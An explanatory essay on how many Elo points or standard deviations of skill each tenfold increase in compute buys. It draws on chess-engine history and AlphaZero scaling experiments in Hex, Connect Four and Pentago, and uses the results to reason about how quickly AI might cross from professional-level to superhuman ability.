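# How much skill a tenfold increase in compute buys, and what that implies for the speed of AI takeoff

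## What it means to gain skill from compute

AI systems generally improve when their developers use more computation. A chess program plays better when it examines more positions before each move, and a language model answers more exam questions correctly when it is trained on more text with more computation. If a system now performs like a skilled professional in some field, how much more compute would it need to reach a level no human could match, and how long will that take?

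Takeoff is the passage of AI from roughly human ability to superintelligence, which the forecasting group AI Futures (2025) describes as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A takeoff is fast if it takes months to about a year, and slow if it takes many years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses different thresholds in his book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 6*, his slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and his moderate one months or years, which leaves "fast" for minutes, hours or days. A six-month takeoff is therefore fast by the first definition but moderate by Bostrom's.

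### Counting compute

Compute means arithmetic operations. Researchers measure increases in it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), because the amounts are enormous and because skill tends to change more regularly when compute is multiplied by a fixed factor than when a fixed amount is added. One OOM is a factor of ten, and six OOMs are a factor of a million. A doubling is about 0.3 of an OOM, and a tripling is about half of one.

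Training compute is the operations that go into producing a model. Inference compute is the operations the system performs each time someone uses it, including search through possible moves in a game and the long written reasoning that many recent language models produce before they answer. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) treats inference compute as an adjustable budget. The operator can use more of it for extra samples, more reasoning steps, deeper search or more rounds of checking, without changing the model's parameters, which are the numbers set by training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that extra inference compute improves only the query at hand. An operator can, however, save it for the hard queries. The two kinds of compute can partly substitute for each other, and the survey cites cases in which a smaller model beat a much larger one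 under matched inference budgets. But there is no reason to expect a tenfold increase in each to add the same amount of skill, so any measured gain has to be labelled with the kind of compute that produced it.

Better methods complicate the count, because a newer model may match an older one with a fraction of the arithmetic. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a paper from the research institute Epoch AI, describes the gain from innovation in the same way, as the increase in scale that would achieve the same performance without it. If a new training method needs a tenth of the compute to reach the same performance, a company that adopts it gains one OOM of effective compute without buying more chips.

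Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, estimate that effective compute for the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. Raw compute grew by a factor of 300,000, and efficiency contributed the remaining factor of 25. In OOMs, the two factors add: about 5.5 from raw compute plus 1.4 from efficiency makes 6.9.

This bookkeeping assumes that a better method saves the same factor of compute at every scale, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that it may not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it displaced. The researchers trained both at a range of small sizes and measured how much compute each needed to reach a given accuracy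 in predicting text. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less at a higher level. The same innovation was thus worth 0.9 OOMs of compute at one point and almost 1.5 at the other. All the models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the gap at modern scale has to be extrapolated, but the experiment is enough to show that no single factor converts a better method into effective compute at every scale.

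A different limitation matters more for superhuman performance. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes that algorithmic progress may reduce the compute needed for abilities AI already has faster than it extends the frontier. A method that achieves professional-level play with a hundredth of the compute doesn't necessarily bring better-than-champion play any closer. *GATE* still uses the concept as a simplification, which seems reasonable as long as readers don't treat an estimate of "six OOMs" as precise.

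Claims about how much skill effective compute adds can also be circular. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) observes that any figure for effective compute depends on a chosen measure of performance. If performance defines effective compute, then saying how much skill a tenfold increase adds is informative only when someone has separately measured how skill rises with raw compute while the method stays the same. Researchers can run that experiment for small board games, but the training compute of the largest language models is often not public, so outsiders have to estimate it.

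### Measuring skill

In chess and similar games the usual measure is the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised. Only differences between ratings have meaning. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(-d/400))

For a difference of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, ten to that power is about 0.32, and 1 divided by 1.32 is about 0.76, so the stronger player should collect about 76 points from 100 games. The official conversion table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), also gives .76 for differences of 198 to 206 points. At 400 points the formula gives 0.91 and the table .92. *Some comments on the Rating system*, an older FIDE handbook page, describes the formula as a close approximation to the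 tables. The discrepancy is too small to matter for anything that follows.

Each additional 400 points of rating difference multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. But ratings are comparable only within the pool of players who produced them. A program that has played only other programs may have a very precise rating that can't safely be compared with a grandmaster's.

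Examinations and scientific research have no opponents, so a comparison across fields needs another unit. The standard deviation (SD) measures how far a performer is from the average of a stated human population, assuming that skill in that population follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Greenblatt (2025), in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, illustrates the unit with a profession of 2 million people. The ranks below are his rounded figures, and the last column comes from the unrounded normal curve.

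| SDs above the median | Rank among 2 million | Improvement in rank over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | – |
| 1 | 300,000 | 3-fold |
| 2 | 50,000 | 7-fold |
| 3 | 2,700 | 17-fold |
| 4 | 63 | 43-fold |
| 5 | just above the best person | 110-fold |

A one-in-a-thousand practitioner, 2,000th on the list, stands at about 3.1 SDs, and the best of all at about 4.9.

Rank order, the position in a list of people from best to worst, is easier to picture than SDs. But each tenfold improvement in rank is worth fewer SDs than the last. In the same profession, moving from 1,000th to 100th is worth 0.60 SDs, from 100th to 10th 0.53, and from 10th to first 0.47. A system that gains a constant number of SDs with each OOM will therefore improve its rank by a larger factor each time. The list also ends at first place, while the SD scale continues past it, although it is harder to say what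 7 SDs means in a field where nobody has ever reached that level.

How many SDs above the mean someone is depends on the population they are compared with. The best person in a field of 20,000 is about 3.9 SDs above the mean, one SD lower than the best in a field of 2 million, but isn't necessarily any worse at the job. FIDE publishes no ratings below 1400, so an SD calculated from its list leaves out the weakest players. Greenblatt concedes that he bases his estimates of SDs within professions partly on tests such as the SAT, the American college admission test, which a much wider population takes. If professionals vary less in skill than test takers do, an SD among professionals is a smaller difference in skill.

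Converting ratings into SDs requires another guess. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, took one SD of chess performance to be about 300 Elo points, which would make the 200-point advantage above two-thirds of an SD. She presented the calculation as very rough. If one SD were 200 points, the same advantage would be a full SD, and every estimate based on it would rise by half.

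### Where the human range begins

The human range is the span of skill between a specified low performer and the best human. The upper end is usually clear, but the choice of low performer can change the answer by more than most measurement errors.

In chess, the width of the human range depends on the skill level it is measured from. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research project AI Impacts, puts a beginner at about 800 Elo points, an average player at 1500, a professional at 2200 and the highest rating on record at 2882. The range up to that record is 2,082 points from a beginner, 1,382 from an average player and 682 from a professional, so it is about a third as wide from a professional as from a beginner.

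The time AI takes to cross the human range also depends on where the range is taken to begin. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) reports that programs for the board game Go took twenty years to get from weaker than heavily handicapped children to better than any human, but six months to get from never having won a professional game to overwhelming world champion. Both figures describe the same programs reaching the same endpoint, yet they give very different impressions of how fast AI passes through human ability.

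Comparisons between fields can cause the same confusion, because the reported times cover different ranges of skill and are misleading without their endpoints. AI Impacts counts about 49 years for chess, from beginner to superhuman. For ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives 3 years from the level of an untrained human to that of a trained one. Machines had taken more than 14 years to reach the untrained level. A list by AI Impacts (2020) gives about 20 years for the video game StarCraft, but only up to a high professional level, below the best players.

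The range of skill relevant to takeoff naturally starts at the skilled professional and extends beyond the best human. It leaves out the progress from beginner to competence, which takes up most of the historical record in chess.

### From skill to years

With skill in SDs and compute in OOMs, the time to cross any span follows from one relation:

years to cross = width in SDs / (SD per OOM × OOMs gained per year)

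Dividing the width by the SD per OOM gives the number of OOMs required. Dividing that number by the OOMs gained per year gives the time in years.

In an invented example, a system starts at 2 SDs, about 50,000th in the profession of 2 million, and strongly superhuman performance begins at 8 SDs, some 3 SDs beyond the best person. The range between them is 6 SDs wide. If each OOM adds 1.5 SDs, the system needs 4 OOMs, a ten-thousandfold increase, to cross it. If developers gain half an OOM a year, roughly a tripling, that takes 8 years, and the system passes the best professional after 4. (The half is a placeholder; Greenblatt's figure for recent growth in effective compute is about 1.2 OOMs a year.) If each OOM adds only half as much skill, 0.75 SDs, the system needs 8 OOMs and the time doubles to 16 years. Crossing the range in one year at 1.5 SDs per OOM would require a gain of 4 OOMs a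 year, eight times the pace in the example.

The relation treats both rates as constant, but either can change. Greenblatt himself suspects that a constant number of SDs per OOM overestimates the speed of progress around the level of the best humans. If a rate changes, each stretch has to be calculated separately. If the system in the example gained 1.5 SDs per OOM up to the level of the best professional and 0.75 beyond it, it would need 2 OOMs for the first stretch and 4 for the second, which would take 12 years in total. Both rates must also refer to the same kind of compute, since growth in training budgets is little use for predicting gains from longer search.

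We can infer only the product of the two rates, skill per OOM and OOMs per year, from past crossing times. Computers may have taken 49 years over chess because each OOM added little skill or because compute grew slowly. Separating the two rates requires experiments or records that relate playing strength directly to compute.

The SD per OOM leaves out some of what compute can do. Greenblatt supposes that developers would use part of each OOM of effective compute to run three times as many copies of the system at 1.25 times the speed, while skill rose by about 1.2 SDs. He describes the skill gain as "maybe a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars". Skill is also distinct from results, since a chess program 3 SDs better than the world champion still cannot do better than win.

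Bostrom, following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, expects the range of human intelligence to be a narrow band on the scale of possible intelligence, which AI could cross almost at once. Based on the history of game-playing programs, Grace expects the range to be wide and AI to take years to cross it, though its width is still disputed.

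## Chess: sixty years of faster search

Chess has the longest record of machine skill measured against human skill, and nearly all the compute behind that record was used for inference. Programmers write the rules a traditional chess program uses to judge positions. During a game, the program chooses each move by searching possible continuations, and a faster computer lets it search more of them in the same time.

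### How search produces strength

Chess programs look ahead to positions that could arise and estimate how likely each is to lead to a win (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*). In the basic procedure, minimax, the program lists its own possible moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, down to some fixed depth. It scores the positions at that depth and works backwards, assuming that each player will choose their own best move.

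The unit of search depth is the ply, a single move by one player. The developers of Stockfish, the leading program of recent years, give the example of a forced checkmate in five moves, which a program must search nine plies to find. A program that searches only eight plies chooses its move without taking the mate into account.

Each extra ply multiplies the work. If every position offered 10 moves, looking four plies ahead would mean evaluating 10,000 positions, and six plies would mean a million. In general, as Chess Programming Wiki's *Playing Strength* also notes for search time, the work grows as

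positions searched = b^d

where d is the depth in plies and b is the effective branching factor, the number of moves the program follows up at each ply on average. It follows that a tenfold increase in compute adds 1 / log10(b) plies, however deep the program already searches.

Most positions offer 20 to 40 moves, but programs discard most of them without examining them further. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites a 1991 estimate that a sixfold increase in speed allows one more ply, or 1.3 plies per tenfold increase. Stockfish 15.1 discards so many moves that its branching factor at depth 50 is about 1.5, which gives 5.7 plies per tenfold increase. Those plies are worth less because the program abandons most lines early. Its developers acknowledge that it sometimes misses short checkmates that a full search would find.

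So multiplying compute by a constant adds a constant number of plies. Whether it also adds a constant number of Elo points depends on whether each extra ply adds the same number of points. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, tested this in the 1970s by playing copies of Belle against each other at different search depths. According to Grace, he found that each extra ply added around 200 points at ratings between 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. If each ply takes six times as much compute as the last, 200 points per ply is 257 points per tenfold increase in compute. The matches were only twenty games long, so the individual results are rough, but the computer scientist Monty Newborn also found smaller gains at higher ratings in a similar study.

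### Estimates from six decades

In a 2005 oral history, Ken Thompson recalled that in the early 1980s his chess machine Belle gained a hundred points for every doubling of speed. That is about 330 points per OOM, since an OOM is 3.32 doublings. He expected the gains to level off eventually, but they hadn't yet and he couldn't tell when they would. The IBM engineers who built Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, planned on a lower figure of 200 points per OOM, according to Neil Thompson and colleagues.

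Grace's 2015 essay for AI Impacts gives a lower figure, 30 to 60 points per doubling of hardware. According to her earlier report, this figure comes from a rating list that compared versions of the program Rybka running on different numbers of processors. Adding processors raises a program's rating less than speeding up a single processor by the same factor. *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023), a compilation of Stockfish test data, includes a match in which eight parallel threads beat a single thread by 327 points, and another in which the eight threads lost by 66 points to a single thread given eight times as much time.

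The Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list provides a second check that holds the software constant. In 2008 the association moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average rating rose by 120 points. Grace estimates that the 64-bit system accounts for around 30 of those points, which leaves 90 for eight times the compute, or about 100 points per tenfold increase.

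Thompson and colleagues took a much longer view. They assembled ratings and speeds for programs from 1957, when Alex Bernstein wrote one that could play a full game, to 2019. For the years up to 2006 they used games against people, and after that the World Computer Chess Championship, where programs play each other. Their measure of compute is the number of positions a program examines per second. A straight line through 31 programs gives

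Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log10(positions per second)

The 242-point estimate has a standard error of 16 points. The line accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings, and individual programs typically lie about 180 points above or below it.

| Source | What varied | Elo per OOM | SD per OOM, at 300 Elo per SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ken Thompson, early 1980s | Speed of one machine | 332 | 1.1 |
| Deep Blue team, 1990s | Speed of one machine | 200 | 0.7 |
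| Grace, Rybka | Number of processors | 100–200 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Grace, Swedish list | Computers under the same programs | 100 | 0.3 |
| Thompson and colleagues | Speed and software, 1957–2019 | 242 | 0.8 |

Grace got the 300 points per SD in the last column by dividing a human range of about 2,000 points by seven SDs, which gives 286, and rounding up. The error in that guess is the same for every row, so it doesn't affect how the estimates compare with each other.

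### From beginner to champion

At 242 points per OOM, the 2,082 points between a beginner and the human record of 2882 correspond to 8.6 OOMs, a 400-millionfold increase in speed. Thompson and colleagues find that the speed of chess programs grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 OOMs. At that rate, programs should have taken about 61 years to go from beginner level to the human record. By AI Impacts' count, they took 49, from Bernstein's program in 1957 to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish list.

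The two agree about as closely as can be expected from the data, because the start and end dates of the 49 years are both uncertain. AI Impacts could find no transparent source for the earliest ratings and relied on a diagram by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* dates superhuman play to Deep Blue's victory in 1997, which would shorten the 49 years to 40. But winning one match doesn't establish a higher rating than the loser's. Deep Blue was also a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, whereas the Swedish list rated programs on ordinary home computers.

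By the same regression, closing the 682-point gap between a professional and the record takes 2.8 OOMs, or about 20 years at the historical rate of growth in speed.

### What the regression leaves out

Programmers improved their software throughout these decades, but the regression has no separate term for it. Since speed and software both improved almost every year, a line fitted to speed alone includes the effects of both. Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year and speed by 0.14 OOMs a year, which gives 269 points per OOM, close to 242. This ratio would be the same whether faster computers had produced all of the improvement or only half of it.

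For the same reason, the 88% isn't compute's share of the progress. Thompson and colleagues treat the remaining 12% as the room left for algorithmic improvement independent of computing power, but that doesn't follow from the regression. They are more careful in their conclusion, where they note that compute's contribution implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use it.

The researchers also ran a stricter test, which removes the shared upward trend by comparing changes in rating with changes in speed. It gives 93 points per OOM, with a standard error of 55, and explains only 3% of the variation. The true effect is probably larger. As the researchers point out, the test picks up only immediate effects, while programmers may need years to exploit new hardware. Errors in the recorded speeds would also pull the estimate towards zero. But even two standard errors above the estimate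 is only about 200 points, so the test offers little support for attributing the full 242 to speed.

Stockfish 8, a version from 2016, shows how far software alone can raise a program's rating above what the regression predicts. It was rated 3302 on a computer where it examined 777,000 positions a second, less than 1/250 of Deep Blue's speed. The regression predicts about 2500 at that speed. The 800-point gap is too large to be explained by the mismatch between ratings from different pools of players.

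### One program at many speeds

The cleanest way to isolate compute is to keep the program fixed and vary only how much it can search. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, did this with Stockfish 8. The program had earned a rating of 3302 while searching about 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke had it play a copy with half the thinking time, converted the score into a rating difference, and subtracted that from 3302 to get the copy's rating. That copy then played one with half its own time, and so on through twelve halvings, down to 4,300 positions per move. The matches were 100 games each at first and 1,000 each in the second half of the series.

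The first halving of compute lowered the rating by 14 points and the last by 335. The losses in between are uneven, so the table groups the halvings in fours, with each group covering a sixteenfold range of compute.

| Positions per move | Rating | Elo per doubling, average | Elo per OOM | SD per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 1903 to 2802 | 225 | 747 | 2.5 |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 2802 to 3205 | 101 | 335 | 1.1 |
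| 1.1 to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 24 | 81 | 0.3 |

The much-quoted 14-point difference is weak evidence on its own, because its standard error would be about 15 points even if 80 of the 100 games were draws. But the decline over the whole series is far too large to be chance. It also fits Hippke's earlier figures of about 300 points per doubling at very low compute, 70 where programs normally operate and 30 after ten or so doublings, posted a few days before in a comment on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*

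On Stockfish 8's curve, going from a professional rating of 2200 to the human record takes only 1.1 orders of magnitude of compute, compared with 2.8 on the historical regression. The next 420 points, up to 3302, take another 2.3. The human professional range happens to lie on the steep part of the curve, which flattens mostly after the program has passed the best human players.

The steep part of the curve may be too steep. Matches between versions of one program exaggerate rating differences. Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 are 631 points apart in the project's own tests, but only 379 on a list that includes many other programs. Hippke also suspects that nobody optimises Stockfish for a few thousand positions per move, so a program written for such slow machines might lose fewer rating points.

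### Why the curve flattens

Two programs that hardly ever make a losing mistake will draw most of their games, and a draw between unequal players pulls their ratings together. Stockfish's developers describe a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws as a convincing victory, but its score of 58.5 out of 100 corresponds to a difference of only 60 Elo points. Without the draws, 19 wins in 21 games would correspond to a difference of about 390.

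More thinking time makes draws more common. On one large rating list, programs drew 31.0% of games when they had 4 minutes for 40 moves and 37.2% when they had 40 minutes, ten times as long, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Between top programs of similar strength starting from balanced positions, the draw rate approaches 100%.

In 2016 the chess programmer Andreas Strangmüller ran matches of 3,000 games between two copies of the program Komodo 9.3, one with twice as much thinking time as the other. Participants in the forum thread *Doubling of time control* fitted curves to his results. One extrapolation suggested that at a rating of 3,700 to 3,800, doubling the time again would gain nothing and Komodo would draw every game against itself. A curve fitted to one program's results can't show where the limit is for chess as a whole, and AI Impacts knew of no particular upper bound in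 2020, when the best program on the Swedish list was rated 3,558. But if perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a limit must exist, and a program close to it makes few mistakes that extra compute could remove.

The point at which gains from more search start to shrink depends on the program and on how the test is set up. Going from about 2 million to 4 million positions per move, the older program Houdini 3 still gained 79 points, while Stockfish 8 gained 28. In the *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* data, a 1% increase in speed is worth 1.43 points in games with about a minute per player and 2.10 points in games of about ten seconds. If those rates held over a tenfold increase, they would amount to 331 and 486 points per OOM. The 331 figure is several times what Hippke found at similar amounts of search.

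The choice of openings may explain part of this gap. Stockfish's developers note that starting from positions that favour one side reduces draws and widens rating differences. If openings do explain part of the gap, some of the flattening in Hippke's series comes from the rating scale, because the extra search still finds better moves but they seldom change the result of a game that starts from a balanced position.

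### Old programs on new computers

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) used 10,000 simulated matches to estimate that Stockfish 8 would reach Kasparov's rating of 2850 on a 486 desktop computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue reached that level on a supercomputer. When Hippke later measured Stockfish's speed on old processors directly, instead of inferring it from general speed ratings, the estimate moved to 1997. Home computers running the software of their own day reached Kasparov's level around 2006. By either estimate, the better software was equivalent to roughly ten years of hardware progress, which the 2020 study put at two to three OOMs of compute.

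The AI researcher Paul Christiano also wanted the experiment done in the other direction. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, he offered prizes of up to $10,000 for matches that would separate three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The third matters because programmers design for the machines they have, so an old program may not have been designed to make good use of ten million positions per move.

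Hippke tested Rebel 6, one of the strongest programs of the 1990s, which had a rating of 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. On a modern machine, where it searched about 200 times as many positions per move, it played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drew 18 and lost the rest. That put it 941 ± 63 points behind. Stockfish 13 is rated 3630, so Rebel's rating on the new machine was about 2689, a gain of 274 points for 2.3 OOMs, or 119 per OOM. Stockfish 8 gained several times as much per OOM in the same rating range.

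Of the 1,215 points between Rebel on its Pentium and Stockfish 13 on a modern machine, Hippke therefore attributed 23% to compute and 77% to software. Compute's share was larger in the eight years between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13. Desktop computers became about eight times faster in that time, and giving the older version the extra speed raised its rating by 189 points. That is half of the gap between the two versions on the list with many programs, or 30% of the larger gap in Stockfish's own tests. Grace used rating lists and also concluded that hardware could account for about half of the progress in chess, though she called the estimates very noisy.

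These percentages depend on which change comes first. Hippke's 23% is what new hardware adds to the old program. Stockfish 13 matches the modernised Rebel with 20,000 positions per move, and a straight line from there to its full strength gives it a rating of about 2,900 at the 90,000 positions the Pentium allowed. If the new program is installed on the old computer first, software therefore contributes about 480 points and hardware 730, and compute's share rises from 23% to 60%. Most of the points whose attribution depends on the order come from the two improvements together, since Stockfish 13 gains much more from additional compute than Rebel does.

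Some of what counts as software here also took compute to make. According to the Stockfish documentation page *Syzygy tablebases*, the neural network that now evaluates positions was about 250 points stronger than the hand-written evaluation it replaced. The developers train that network on graphics processors and test changes to the program by playing very large numbers of fast games. Christiano wanted to exclude such knowledge if an older team would have lacked the compute to produce it. Precomputed tables of perfect endgame play, another product of large computers, matter much less. In the project's tests, reported in *Useful data*, the tables added 15.8 points to Stockfish 8 and 2.7 to Stockfish 15.

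For a program on roughly the hardware it was designed for, compute alone has usually added 100 to 200 points per OOM, or 0.3 to 0.7 SDs. The historical figure of 242 points is better read as the combined effect of an OOM of speed and the software progress of the same years.

Counting better software as effective compute gives a third figure. Rebel needed 16 million positions per move to match Stockfish 13 at 20,000, so Stockfish was 800 times as efficient at that level, a gain of 2.9 OOMs. Adding the 2.3 OOMs from faster hardware gives 5.2 OOMs of effective compute for 1,215 points. That is about 230 points per OOM, or a little under 0.8 SDs, if the two programs do a similar amount of arithmetic per position. But the 800-fold saving applies only around a rating of 2,700. At Stockfish 13's full strength it would be far larger, if Rebel could reach that level at all.

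## Hex, Connect Four and Pentago: controlled training runs

Small board games isolate the effect of compute better than the chess record does, because in chess computers and software improved together. Researchers can use one learning algorithm to train hundreds of agents from scratch with different amounts of compute, then have the agents play each other. Since the algorithm stays the same, differences in strength come mostly from the amount of compute and how the researchers split it between larger networks and longer training. Some of these games are small enough for a solver, a program that works out the best move in any position. Researchers can use it to check whether agents that have stopped improving have reached perfect play.

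The board-game experiments all use AlphaZero, an algorithm that DeepMind developed for chess, Go and shogi. It learns by playing against itself (self-play) and sees no human games. A neural network estimates who will win from a given position and which moves deserve attention. Before each move, a search uses those estimates to explore the most promising continuations. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the actual results and to the moves the search preferred. A better network strengthens the search, which then produces better games to learn from. Compute therefore matters both in training and at every move, but most of the results below concern training compute, which hardly figures in the chess record.

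### Hex on seven board sizes

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. Draws are impossible, and changing the board size makes the game easier or harder. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero agents on boards from 3 to 9 cells wide. For each board size, he found the strongest agent at every level of training compute. This frontier shows how strong an agent can get with a given amount of compute when the network size and training length are chosen well.

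The frontier has the same shape on every board. It is flat at the smallest budgets, where the agents play no better than random. It then rises nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute, by 510 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, which Jones rounds to 500. It flattens again when the agents reach perfect play.

A larger board shifts the curve toward more compute but doesn't change the slope of its rising part. Each extra cell of width multiplies the compute needed to improve on random play by about 4, and the compute needed for perfect play by about 7. Going from a width of 3 cells to 9 therefore multiplies the first requirement by about 4,000 (3.6 OOMs) and the second by about 118,000 (5.1 OOMs). With compute held constant, each extra cell of width leaves an agent on the rising part of the curve about 430 points further from perfect play.

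Jones also found that the gap between random and perfect play widens by 500 points per cell, which doesn't fit skill rising at a constant 500 points per OOM. If each added cell multiplies the compute at which skill starts to rise by 4 and the compute needed for perfect play by 7, the range between them grows by only 0.24 OOMs, which is worth about 120 points at that rate. Either the frontier is steeper than 500 points per OOM somewhere, or some of these estimates are imprecise.

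Because of the flat stretch, a forecaster who experimented on a large board with too little compute could multiply the budget several times, see no progress, and wrongly conclude that more compute doesn't help.

### From rating points to odds of winning

A constant number of Elo points per OOM is equivalent to a power law in the odds of winning, as Neumann and Gros pointed out in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022). Since every 400 points multiply the ratio of expected scores by ten, a lead of d points makes that ratio 10^(d/400). Suppose that ratings rise by k points per OOM. An agent with compute C₁ is then ahead of an agent with compute C₂ by

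d = k × log10(C₁/C₂)

and substituting this into the ratio of expected scores gives

ratio of expected scores = (C₁/C₂)^(k/400)

With k = 500, the exponent is 1.25. Doubling the compute multiplies the odds by 2^1.25, or about 2.4, so the agent with more compute wins about 70% of games. With k = 242, the slope of the historical chess regression, the exponent is 0.605, so doubling the compute multiplies the odds by 1.5 and gives an expected score of about 60%.

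Jones describes a toy model, which he credits to Paul Christiano, that gives an exponent of exactly 1, or 400 Elo points per OOM. Each player draws as many random strategies as its compute allows and plays the best of them. If one player draws n strategies and the other m, the best of all n + m is equally likely to be any of them, so it belongs to the first player with probability n/(n + m). A player with twice the compute therefore wins two-thirds of the time. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *When Agents Slow Down*, that keeping the best of several independent attempts gains exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in attempts, whatever the distribution of their quality, provided that exact ties don't occur.

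The Hex agents gained somewhat more from extra compute than repeated blind attempts would have given them, while the chess programs gained less. But repeated blind attempts are only an analogy for training, in which each step builds on the last.

A power law in the odds also means that equal gains in rating have less and less effect on the win rate. At an exponent of 1.25, an agent with ten times its opponent's compute wins about 95% of games, and one with a hundred times wins 99.7%. The second tenfold increase adds as many Elo points as the first but only about five more wins per hundred games. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a win rate always has an upper limit, while the strength behind an Elo rating may not, depending on the game.

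### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros ran a similar experiment on two other games. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. In Pentago, they place marbles on a six-by-six board, rotate one quarter of it after each placement, and try to line up five. A Connect Four player has at most 7 possible moves, and a Pentago player has up to 288. The researchers trained networks with layers between 4 and 256 neurons wide, repeating each training run six times from different random starting points. They then rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents.

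The compute exponent was 0.55 in both Connect Four and Pentago, despite the difference between the games. This equals 220 Elo points per OOM, less than half the slope in Hex. In the tests of network size, the trend stayed straight until Connect Four agents came within about 10 Elo points of a perfect solver. The gains from longer search in chess, by contrast, shrank gradually over a wide range.

The two researchers also measured the effect of network size separately, by training every network for so long that more training would hardly have helped. Under those conditions strength rose with the number of parameters to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, or about 350 points for a tenfold larger network. This slope is steeper because it ignores the cost of training. Dividing the two exponents gives the best use of a limited budget:

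best network size ∝ compute^(0.55/0.88) = compute^0.625

With ten times the compute, a developer should use a network about 4.2 times larger and train it for about 2.4 times as many steps. The sizes of the agents on the measured frontier matched this rule. The rule also implies that training should stop long before the network has learned all it can, because the remaining compute would achieve more in a larger network. By this rule, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used networks up to 100 times too small for their training compute, although Neumann and Gros leave open whether it holds for games as large as Go and chess.

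Ratings from a closed pool of similar agents can mislead, as they do for chess programs. Neumann and Gros therefore created a second set of opponents by adding different amounts of randomness to the Connect Four solver's choice of moves. They recalculated the ratings without games between AlphaZero agents, and the exponent for network size barely changed.

They don't know why the exponent is about 1.3 for Hex but only 0.55 for Connect Four and Pentago. The games may simply differ, or the networks may be responsible, since Jones varied both depth and width while they varied only width. They also left most training settings at their defaults and warn that tuning might change the exponents. The exponent therefore depends on both the game and the training recipe. It varies by more than a factor of two even among small board games that agents learn with the same basic algorithm.

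### Exchanging training for search

Developers can strengthen an AlphaZero agent by training it for longer or by letting it search more before each move. In Hex, Jones found that each tenfold increase in training compute let him cut the compute used at each move by a factor of about 15 without losing strength, until the search had shrunk to a single position. One OOM of training thus replaces about 1.2 OOMs of inference, so an OOM of inference is worth about 0.85 OOMs of training, or some 430 Elo points on the straight part of the curve.

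A developer trains an agent once but runs search at every move. Heavy training therefore uses less total compute if the agent will play millions of games, while heavy search uses less if it only has to find a few very good moves.

The exchange has limits in both directions. Fogelson and colleagues note that the ratings in Jones's experiments eventually stop rising as the search grows. In an appendix, Neumann and Gros gave every Connect Four agent the same compute per move, so larger networks searched fewer positions. Strength rose with network size at first, but the trend broke at a size that depended on the compute per move.

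Much of an agent's strength can come from search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a network of 6.3 million parameters that learned chess from scratch in two and a half days on eight graphics processors. Its rating was 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. If play without search counts as one evaluation, the rating rose 1,593 points over five OOMs of inference compute, an average of 319 per OOM. With only two measurements, we can't tell whether the gains shrank as search increased.

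### Why strength rises so regularly, and where it stops

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) examines whether the power law results from differences in how often positions occur. The opening position appears in every game, each position after the first move appears in only some games, and most later positions almost never appear. When the researchers ranked positions by frequency, the nth most common one had a frequency proportional to 1/n^α, with α between about 0.8 and 1.0. Word frequencies in ordinary text follow a similar pattern, known as Zipf's law.

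The proposed explanation is adapted from a theory of language models by Michaud and colleagues, in which a network learns separate pieces of knowledge, starting with the most common, and each piece takes up a fixed amount of the network's capacity. A network ten times larger can learn ten times as many pieces, but the additional ones are rarer, so they reduce its average error by less.

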